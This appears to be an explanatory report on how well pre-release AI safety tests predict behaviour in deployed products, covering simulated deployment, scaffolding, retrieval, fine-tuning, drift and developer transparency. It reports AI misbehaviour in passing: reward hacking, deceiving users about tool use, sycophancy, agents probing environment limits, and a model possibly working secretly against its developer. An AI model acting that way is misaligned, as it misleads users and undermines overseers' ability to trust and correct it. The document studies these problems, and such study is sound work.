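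OpenAI has tried to reduce the difference between tests and real use by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

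One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared how well simulated conversations and OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble in the past, predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The standard test did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The models also classified the simulated conversations as tests far less often than they did the usual evaluations.

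Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Suppose the forecast for the clinic's letter tool is one missed allergy in 1,000 summaries, and it could be wrong by a factor of five either way. The real rate would then lie between one in 200 and one in 5,000. Instead of the expected one injury every ten years, the clinic could see anything from one every two years to one every fifty.

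In the most rigorous part of the study, which covered GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially. The method is still useful because those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release, but it is better at warning of change than at measuring absolute risk.

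The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the work as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or about one in 2,800. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. That estimate is encouraging for ordinary chat, but tools are hard to simulate when their results depend on a changing database or website.

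Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI's updates to the instructions the model receives. A single rate measured before release can't describe a model's behaviour throughout its time in service.

The study used the same automated grader for the simulated and the real replies, so a mistake in the replies that the grader couldn't detect would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. The main experiments also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and requests sent through the programming interface, which the clinic's software firm uses to reach its model.

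### Rare failures and neglected uses

Testers looking for rare failures often choose prompts that are likely to cause them. This is efficient, but it doesn't show how often the failures will happen in ordinary use. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, whose prompts are designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains a prompt of this kind, a 10% failure rate means one bad answer in 100,000 conversations. If one in 100 does, the same 10% failure rate means one bad answer in 1,000 conversations.

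A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem but contains few examples of anything rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 33,000. If a service gave ten million replies a day, a fault just below that limit could occur nearly 300 times a day without showing up in the test. The clinic has the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it tries to rule out rare errors in its summaries.

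Failure rates are especially hard to estimate for smaller languages. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in a certain language. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would contain about 130 in that language, and even if none of them went wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%. Nepali speakers who text in Latin letters would be an even smaller group. Testers can collect extra conversations in these languages, but there will be few to collect if people have given up on a service because it doesn't understand them.

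Images and sound get less attention than text. The OpenAI experiments left out attached files, and *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model products, covers only systems whose input and output are text. A developer can't assume that a text-based result will hold for a recording of a consultation or a photograph of a prescription, where the model might misread the dose even if it then reasons correctly.

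Long tasks cause a different problem, because an agent has more opportunities to go wrong and each mistake can affect the next step. METR's time horizon covers long tasks, but most employers need an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. The chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then

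0.5^(*t*/8)

For a 99% chance of success, *t* is only about seven minutes. Real agents don't fail at such a steady rate, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can learn about reliable work from a 50% score. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that agents are consistently less reliable on real tasks than their benchmark results suggest. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests in which several agents interact are still underdeveloped.

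### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can give people a model and measure what they do with it, instead of inferring from the model's answers what people could do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

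The result is striking because developers were adding safeguards at the time. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for models released in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A written test would score a model's correct explanation of a procedure as a success, even if the person following it then contaminated the sample.

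The trial doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary. If the two groups were equal in size, each had about 76 people. If 10% of novices would complete the tasks without AI, a trial of this size would usually detect a rise to 28% but would miss a rise to 20% more often than not. The trial would then be good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, doubling the number of novices who could make it would matter a great deal.

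Models have also improved since the laboratory trial. Most participants in Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2 thought they had needed the model to finish in time, but people can misjudge how they would have done without it. Repeating the trial with a current model would be more informative than adding another set of biology questions.

Such trials are uncommon. Ziosi and colleagues explain that realistic evaluations are slow and expensive when they need many qualified participants, and that some would create security risks. Detecting small effects also requires very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the fraud example, researchers would need about 7,700 attempts with the model and another 7,700 without it. They could not reasonably try to defraud 15,000 real bank customers, and volunteers who knew the study was about fraud would probably be more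 suspicious than usual.

### Nobody knows how often the harm happens

Records of past harm could supply some of the numbers that tests can't, but they are sparse. *RealHarm* reviewed hundreds of possible incidents and could fully document only 68. It relied on public reports, so it missed anything that companies had not made public, and it warns against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without a count of the uses in which nothing went wrong.

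Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap for scams, fraud and blackmail. These harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. A bank probably doesn't hear from customers who deleted the message or were too embarrassed to report their loss, and it usually can't tell whether a criminal used an AI model.

The developer may see one account asking for hundreds of similar messages without knowing whether anybody paid. Combining its records with the bank's could help estimate the number of attempts and the success rate, although the two companies would have to protect their customers' privacy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, public incident databases are voluntary and do not work well together, and developers disclose little about how people use their models.

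### Risk models with numbers

Some researchers are adapting methods from nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity to combine the existing evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that a team has applied to nine cybersecurity risks. The team chooses representative scenarios and breaks each into steps. It estimates the chance of success at each step without AI, then uses benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes those chances. It then combines the estimates statistically.

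For the bank, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Without the new model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The message gets past the spam filter | 50% | 50% |
| The customer replies | 10% | 15% |
| The customer agrees to pay | 40% | 40% |
| The bank fails to stop the payment | 50% | 50% |
| All four happen | 1% | 1.5% |

The developer can now look for a test of one step, getting a customer to reply, which is easier than testing "fraud". The table also shows how other people could reduce the risk. If the bank improved its checks so that only a third of the payments went through, the overall success rate would fall back to 1% without any change to the model.

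A risk model can also treat uncertainty more sensibly than the earlier table, which combined the worst case for one number with the worst case for the other. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of each range, that the errors are independent, and that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The rise in the success rate spans a factor of 10, which has a logarithm of 1. The number of attempts spans a factor of 5, with a logarithm of about 0.7. The width of the combined range is

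√(1² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.22

which corresponds to a factor of about 17 instead of 50. The 90% range for the added loss then runs from about €70,000 to €1.15 million. But if a model that makes fraud more profitable also attracts more criminals, the two numbers rise together and the range becomes wider again.

Experts often have to supply the estimates at each step, especially for disasters that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues think there has been too little research on how to use such judgements properly for advanced AI. They also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Some risks are not suited to numerical estimates. Discrimination is difficult to express as a quantity of harm, and there are no relevant historical data on loss of control.

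If a risk can be quantified, it is possible to set a limit on the harm itself. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set limits on capabilities, so outsiders can't compare these limits with the standards of other industries. For now, the best use of a quantitative risk model is to identify which missing number matters most. In the fraud example, the rise in the success rate is the more uncertain of the two, so better tests would be worth paying for, but the assessor would also need the bank's records.

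### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer gives its reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use, with evidence for each one. Suppose a developer argues that its model will add no more than €200,000 a year to the bank's fraud losses because the success rate will rise by no more than half a percentage point, criminals will make no more than 20,000 attempts, and the average loss will stay at €2,000. Readers could see that the developer's tests support only the first claim. They could easily overlook the other two assumptions if the developer published only a reassuring score.

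The case above leaves out the possibility that the model itself increases the number of attempts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case can't give a high level of assurance unless its writers have looked for hazards systematically. STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from industries such as aviation, examines how a system's parts, people and controls can interact to cause a loss. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects in a service. Fixing those defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

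That result concerned the reliability of an ordinary online service, and nobody has shown that STPA works as well for a general-purpose model. Engineers can diagram which components control which in a known service. The developer of a general-purpose model can do this for its own products, but not for products its customers haven't invented yet. The STPA paper also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, partly because they would struggle to rule out the possibility that a model was secretly working against them.

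Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. Safety cases probably do if developers treat them as arguments to test and revise rather than as certificates. The *Singapore Consensus* asks for evaluation reports that state the version tested, the conditions, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and the assumptions that connect the results to a risk. With that information, a critic could at least challenge a specific step in the argument.

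Developers could also publish testable forecasts. OpenAI fixed its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, and so discovered that one was off by a factor of 21. A developer worried about fraud could forecast how many accounts it would close for running scams in the six months after release, then publish the actual number. That number would not measure the victims' losses, but after a few releases outsiders could judge how much to trust the company's forecasts.

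## Do the developer's findings still hold once the model is inside a product?

Some of the developer's findings still hold inside a product. A model that is clearly better than another in the developer's tests often stays better, but failure rates and refusal rates can change a great deal. The software firm that makes the clinic's letter tool adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the model. It may also train the model further, or add and remove filters. The people who use the tool differ from the testers, and the developer may later replace the model. Any of these differences can make a finding that was correct in the developer's tests wrong for the product.

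### Instructions and the way a product divides up the work

Suppose the letter tool splits a long discharge letter into pieces, then asks the model to summarise each piece and combine the summaries. If one piece ends with "allergic to" and the next begins with "penicillin", the final summary may omit the allergy. A developer that tested the model on whole letters would not have seen this fault.

Engineers call the software around a model a scaffold and this cut-and-combine design map-reduce. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models without a scaffold and with three kinds: map-reduce, one that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and one that uses several agents. The 60,112 scored answers covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers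 by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points.

Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't publish one correction for customers to apply to its test scores. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, but the overall map-reduce result held without that model in the analysis.

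Part of the effect probably came from the question format. The map-reduce software usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question up, so the model answered an open question. Even without a scaffold, switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes this gap to the measurement, since the two formats also need different scoring methods. The gap still matters to a buyer, because people who use a letter tool don't give it multiple-choice questions.

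### Documents and tools

Many products search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually makes answers more accurate, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), the model Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with them, even when the documents were safe.

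Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models and varied only the Wikipedia articles that came with each question. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
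|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Harmful responses rose mainly when a document contained the answer, even if it came from an ordinary encyclopedia. With unrelated documents, the models were less likely to answer, partly because they replied that the documents lacked the information. This is evidence against the idea that any long text weakens safeguards. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) had attributed most of the decline in safety to the mere presence of retrieved text. In the newer experiment, related documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen.

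The effect therefore depends on both the model and the documents, and the developer usually knows only the model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the terms of service, so it is unclear how large the effect is in the leading models.

Giving a model tools can change how much harm its errors cause, even if the error rate stays the same. A doctor may notice a wrong dose in a summary the model wrote. If the firm lets the model write directly to the prescription record, fewer people may see the mistake before it reaches the patient.

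### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra examples, such as letters in a clinic's preferred style. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. The damage was smaller than with deliberately harmful examples, but a well-meaning company would have less reason to look for it.

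Those models are now old, but later experiments found the same problem in others. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets after removing the safety-related questions. They saved 150 versions during training and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Every model trained on the datasets' original answers complied with substantially more of these requests than before fine-tuning. When the researchers instead trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase disappeared, which suggests that the new content caused it.

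The results also varied by chance. Two versions of Llama trained with the same data and settings but different random numbers complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. A firm that repeats its fine-tuning can't assume that the previous safety result still applies.

Realistic business data can have a larger effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models trained on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking company. The average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal information, as a clinic's letters do.

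A firm that tests only the task it cares about could easily miss such a change. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that models from five families averaged 90% accuracy on their new tasks after fine-tuning, while the success rate of attacks on them rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. The paper's method for restoring safeguards reduced successful attacks in every family without lowering average accuracy, so a company can specialise a model without simply accepting the damage to its safeguards.

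But fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. They found large changes in safety, and often the same model improved on one safety test and got worse on another. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical family became consistently safer after fine-tuning, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

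Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes replied to safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges could not score reliably. The choice of benchmark or judge could change the conclusion.

These experiments mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the clinic worries more about errors such as a missed allergy. Training on medical letters might make those errors less likely but also make the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, so the firm would need to test for each separately.

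### Filters and the people on the other side

A filter can make a product safer than the model inside it. If a filter caught nine in ten of the unsafe answers that Llama-3-8B gave when supplied with safe documents, its rate of unsafe answers would fall from 7.9% to about 0.8%. That is still more than twice the 0.3% measured without documents or a filter. A filter can also cause new failures, such as blocking a letter about an overdose so that the doctor gets no summary.

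A developer's findings may not hold if it tested the model with a filter that the product lacks. For example, a developer might report that its chat service blocks nearly all requests for help with poisons. A firm that downloads the model's weights can't rely on that result, because it doesn't automatically get the filters on the developer's servers.

The same answer can carry different risks for different users. Advice to try fasting may suit many adults but could endanger someone with diabetes. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals created profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then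 with one.

| User | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects. The researchers did not check the judge against a large set of human ratings, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But ratings for the least vulnerable users stayed the same or rose, so the judge was not simply marking answers down whenever it was given a profile.

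In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could solve the problem by explaining their circumstances. They added up to five personal details to each question, choosing either those people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. A developer's finding that its model gives safe health advice may therefore hold for the average user but not for the patients a clinic worries about most.

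### When the developer changes the model

A product's behaviour can change when the underlying model is updated, even if the firm selling the product changes nothing. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. Performance changed considerably between versions and sometimes got worse. GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which partly explained its declines.

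*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5, run through its programming interface in early October 2025, with another team's results from mid-August. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Differences in testing methods might explain the change, but this is less likely because ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times.

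Both ChatGPT-5 tests used the same model name, but the provider can point that name at an updated version, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Firms can often avoid this by requesting a version with a fixed date, but even that may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o produced a strong effect across eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. After checking the model name and procedure, the researchers concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model silently. They had no direct evidence of an update, though, and a fault elsewhere in the system could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

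A planned upgrade can break a product too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tried the same programming tasks on several versions of Claude. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A person might hardly notice the wrapping, but a letter tool that reads the allergy from a particular place could fail to display it. The test was small and done by hand.

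They also saw code from one version pass all its tests one day and fail a security test the next. They suspected a hidden change, but ordinary variation could also explain the result. Chen and colleagues found that the same version sometimes gave a different answer when a question was repeated, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If seven answers in 100 change when the clinic's software firm repeats a test, the firm can learn very little from nine changed answers after an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that none of the earlier studies it reviews states how small a change its method can detect.

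### Which findings carry over

Upstream tests are still useful for choosing a model. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) compared how ten models behaved as agents in 1,000 runs with a nearly empty set of files and 2,400 runs with folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city budget or a hospital's staffing plans. Most of the instructions were very open, such as "Do what you want."

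With these open instructions, the models produced a file or set themselves a task in 16.0% of runs without records and 18.7% with them. The models also ranked similarly in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A buyer who wanted to know which models would produce the most could have learned much of this from the cheaper test without records.

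The test did not usefully predict which models would read the records before acting. The correlation was only 0.19, probably because the nearly empty setting had just two relevant files to read. Models attempted to probe the limits of the environment 60% less often when they had records to work with, so the upstream test overstated this problem.

Even when the models kept their order, their rates often changed. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 10.7% of runs without records and 32.2% with them, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. Models that produced more were also not always more useful. Apertus-8B produced the most in both settings, but it wrote only boilerplate in about half of its open-ended runs with records. The researchers' university needed an assistant to advise on admissions and chose Mistral-Small, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted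 the records or contained only boilerplate.

The study also found that agents told to summarise the files produced something in 86% of runs but read the main records in only half. The clinic's tool avoids this problem by sending the whole letter to the model, but an agent that has to open the letter itself might write a summary without reading it.

The experiments with documents show a similar pattern. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the two safest models both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when the documents contained the answer. Together with the other results, this supports a rough guide:

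| Upstream finding | Does it hold in a product? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data contained | Yes, for the same version | The product cannot change the original training |
| The model has a certain ability | Usually | Most products leave it in place, though a filter may block its use |
| The model lacks a certain ability | Only if the product doesn't supply it | Documents, tools or fine-tuning may fill the gap |
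| One model is better than another | Often, if the gap is large and the test measures the same behaviour | Models can respond differently to the same change |
| How often the model refuses harmful requests | Not reliably | Documents and fine-tuning can change the rate greatly |
| How often the model makes mistakes | Not reliably | The rate depends on the inputs, instructions and scaffold |
| The model's advice is safe | Not for every user | The same advice can harm a more vulnerable person |

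### Who tests the finished product?

A company that sells a product should therefore test the whole system, but few companies publish such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products, five worked through a web browser, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. Nearly all the agents from outside China relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

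For each of the 30 agents, the researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics, including safeguards, risk evaluations and known incidents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that also train the underlying model.

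The business platforms, which a hospital or bank might buy, lacked information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for the chat products. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four made substantive comments.

The platform HubSpot Breeze shows how several companies can contribute to a product without any of them taking responsibility for the whole. It lets a business create an agent from a template, using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the model. An outside firm tested the platform's security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Customers have to set up many of the safeguards themselves, and an agent that starts automatically can work without anyone approving its actions.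 OpenAI can test the model and HubSpot can test the platform without either company testing the agent that a customer finally uses.

The same could happen with the letter tool. The developer tests its model, the software firm passes on the system card, and the clinic takes the card as evidence that the tool is safe. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

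Longer supply chains make it harder to tell whether the developer's findings still hold. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and software. Only 2,008 listed the models they used. Of the models the researchers traced, 42.8% depended on other models. If fine-tuning weakens one model's safeguards, models built on it may inherit the weakness, and their users may never have heard of the company that introduced it.

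Williams and colleagues argue that rules for the original developer can fail if they don't account for what happens downstream. A company that modifies a model can raise the risk by improving the model's abilities or weakening its safeguards, possibly without intending to. The company may know too little about the model to notice, and the original developer can't predict every modification. EU law can treat some modified models as new ones, but the EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects this to affect very few downstream developers.

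Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and a duty on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Given the fine-tuning experiments, a practical first step could be for developers that sell hosted fine-tuning to rerun their safety tests on each customer's version before switching it on. They already have the tests and the model. The software firm would still have to check whether the new version leaves out allergies.

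## Can the developer's own assessment be trusted, and who checks it?

A developer's own assessment deserves most trust where outsiders have repeated the tests or seen the records behind them. So far, outsiders have done this for only a small part of what developers publish. The developer chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and who may investigate further. A software firm that reads a system card sees the outcome of those choices but little of how the developer made them.

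### What developers publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much detail developers give about their models' effects on people and society. The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 came from developers who tested both their own models and other companies'.

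The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report that didn't mention bias got 0 for that topic. A vague statement that the developer checks for bias got 1, a result with little explanation of the method got 2, and an account detailed enough to put the result in context got 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' reports averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected and scored their sources. They scored every developer's release report on all seven topics, and a report got zero for any topic it didn't mention. They found the outside studies by searching for those same topics, so a paper found by searching for bias was bound to say something about it. The averages still suggest that a buyer interested in a model's biases will usually learn more from outside studies than from the release documents, but they don't prove that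 outsiders are three times as thorough in general.

The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not how good the testing was. A developer that ran an excellent bias test but summed it up in one vague line would get 1, while a developer that ran a poor test and described it fully could get 3.

Developers have become less forthcoming on most topics. Averaging the study's quarterly scores for the release reports gives these figures:

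| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | First three quarters of 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and emissions | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Conditions of workers who label data or moderate content | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.23 |

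The 186 release reports average about 0.56 over the whole period, so the figure of 0.77 presumably includes developers' later reports. The mix of companies changed between 2022 and 2025, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave detailed results on bias for three early models (OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2), but only vague statements for its newest release in the study. The decline has not been steady, and bias scores recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although only 11 models came out then.

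To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said their company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped to sell the product, if they affected business results or "if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoided because it could make them look bad. Hate speech got more attention because it could embarrass both the developer and its business customers.

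Other interviewees blamed a lack of staff and good methods. That is a fair explanation for poor reporting on privacy and working conditions, which developers have never reported well, but not for the fall in reporting on energy, which they managed in 2022. Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't establish how common each motive is. The study also left out biological weapons and similar dangers, which developers now cover at length in their system cards, so they may have moved some of their effort there.

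In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 items, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM got 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

The 2024 score of 58 and the 2025 score of 40 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed many items and scored some companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies in 2025, whereas every company had written a report for the index in 2024. But scores also fell for several companies that appeared in both years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each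 lost between two and six.

Companies usually disclosed some tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model saw the test letters and their correct summaries during training, a high score may show only that it remembered them.

Information about what happens after release is also incomplete. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 documents to assess 13 organisations. The leading ones had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models, but the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers increasingly share information privately, which may help a government but not the firm that makes the clinic's letter tool.

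### Why a company might prefer not to look

An example with invented figures illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a developer may avoid tests that could produce unwelcome results. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 million on testing how well its new model reads medical letters. There is a 20% chance that the model has a serious fault. The test would find the fault, and repairing it would delay the release at a cost of $50 million. If the developer skips the test and the fault exists, there is a 30% chance that somebody traces the resulting harm to the model, which would cost the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers.

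expected cost with the test: $1 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $11 million

expected cost without the test: 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million = $6 million

The company saves an average of $5 million by not testing, a figure that excludes the harm to patients. Testing becomes cheaper once the chance of the harm being traced to the model exceeds 55%. Outside scrutiny can therefore lead a developer to test more, even if the outsiders find nothing the developer would have missed. This may also be why everyday errors get less attention than spectacular ones. Missed allergies scattered across 500 clinics are hard to trace to a model, while a model that broke into a hospital's computers would make the news.

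A developer can also make its results look better without stating anything false, by comparing the new model with a weak predecessor or by stopping testing as soon as the result is convenient. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It would add little burden and let a reader see, for example, that a company had stopped testing after its first good result.

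Competition makes the problem worse when buyers can't tell good testing from bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a careful developer pays for its safety work, while a careless one can spend less and make similar claims.

Developers have some incentives to be open. Business customers ask questions before they sign a contract, and the four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. A developer that finds a fault early may avoid an expensive incident. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI, and Brundage and colleagues expect that independent audits would give insurers the data to cover it.

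Reputation gives developers only a limited incentive. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Developers publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI published the worst of its forecasts of misbehaviour, and Anthropic admitted its doubts about whether a model had reached a weapons threshold. These are good signs, but a reader still can't tell what else a company found and did not publish.

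### Who looks from outside?

Outsiders' findings depend on how much access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they can only send requests to the model and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before answering, and white-box access adds the weights and internal calculations. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, including training data, internal documents and versions without safeguards.

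| Who checks | Access they usually get | What they need for deeper work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | The same as any customer | Legal protection for safety research, and the developer's records | Universities and research funders |
| Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | The model shortly before release, for days or weeks | Versions without safeguards, internal records and time with staff | Donors, grants and sometimes developers |
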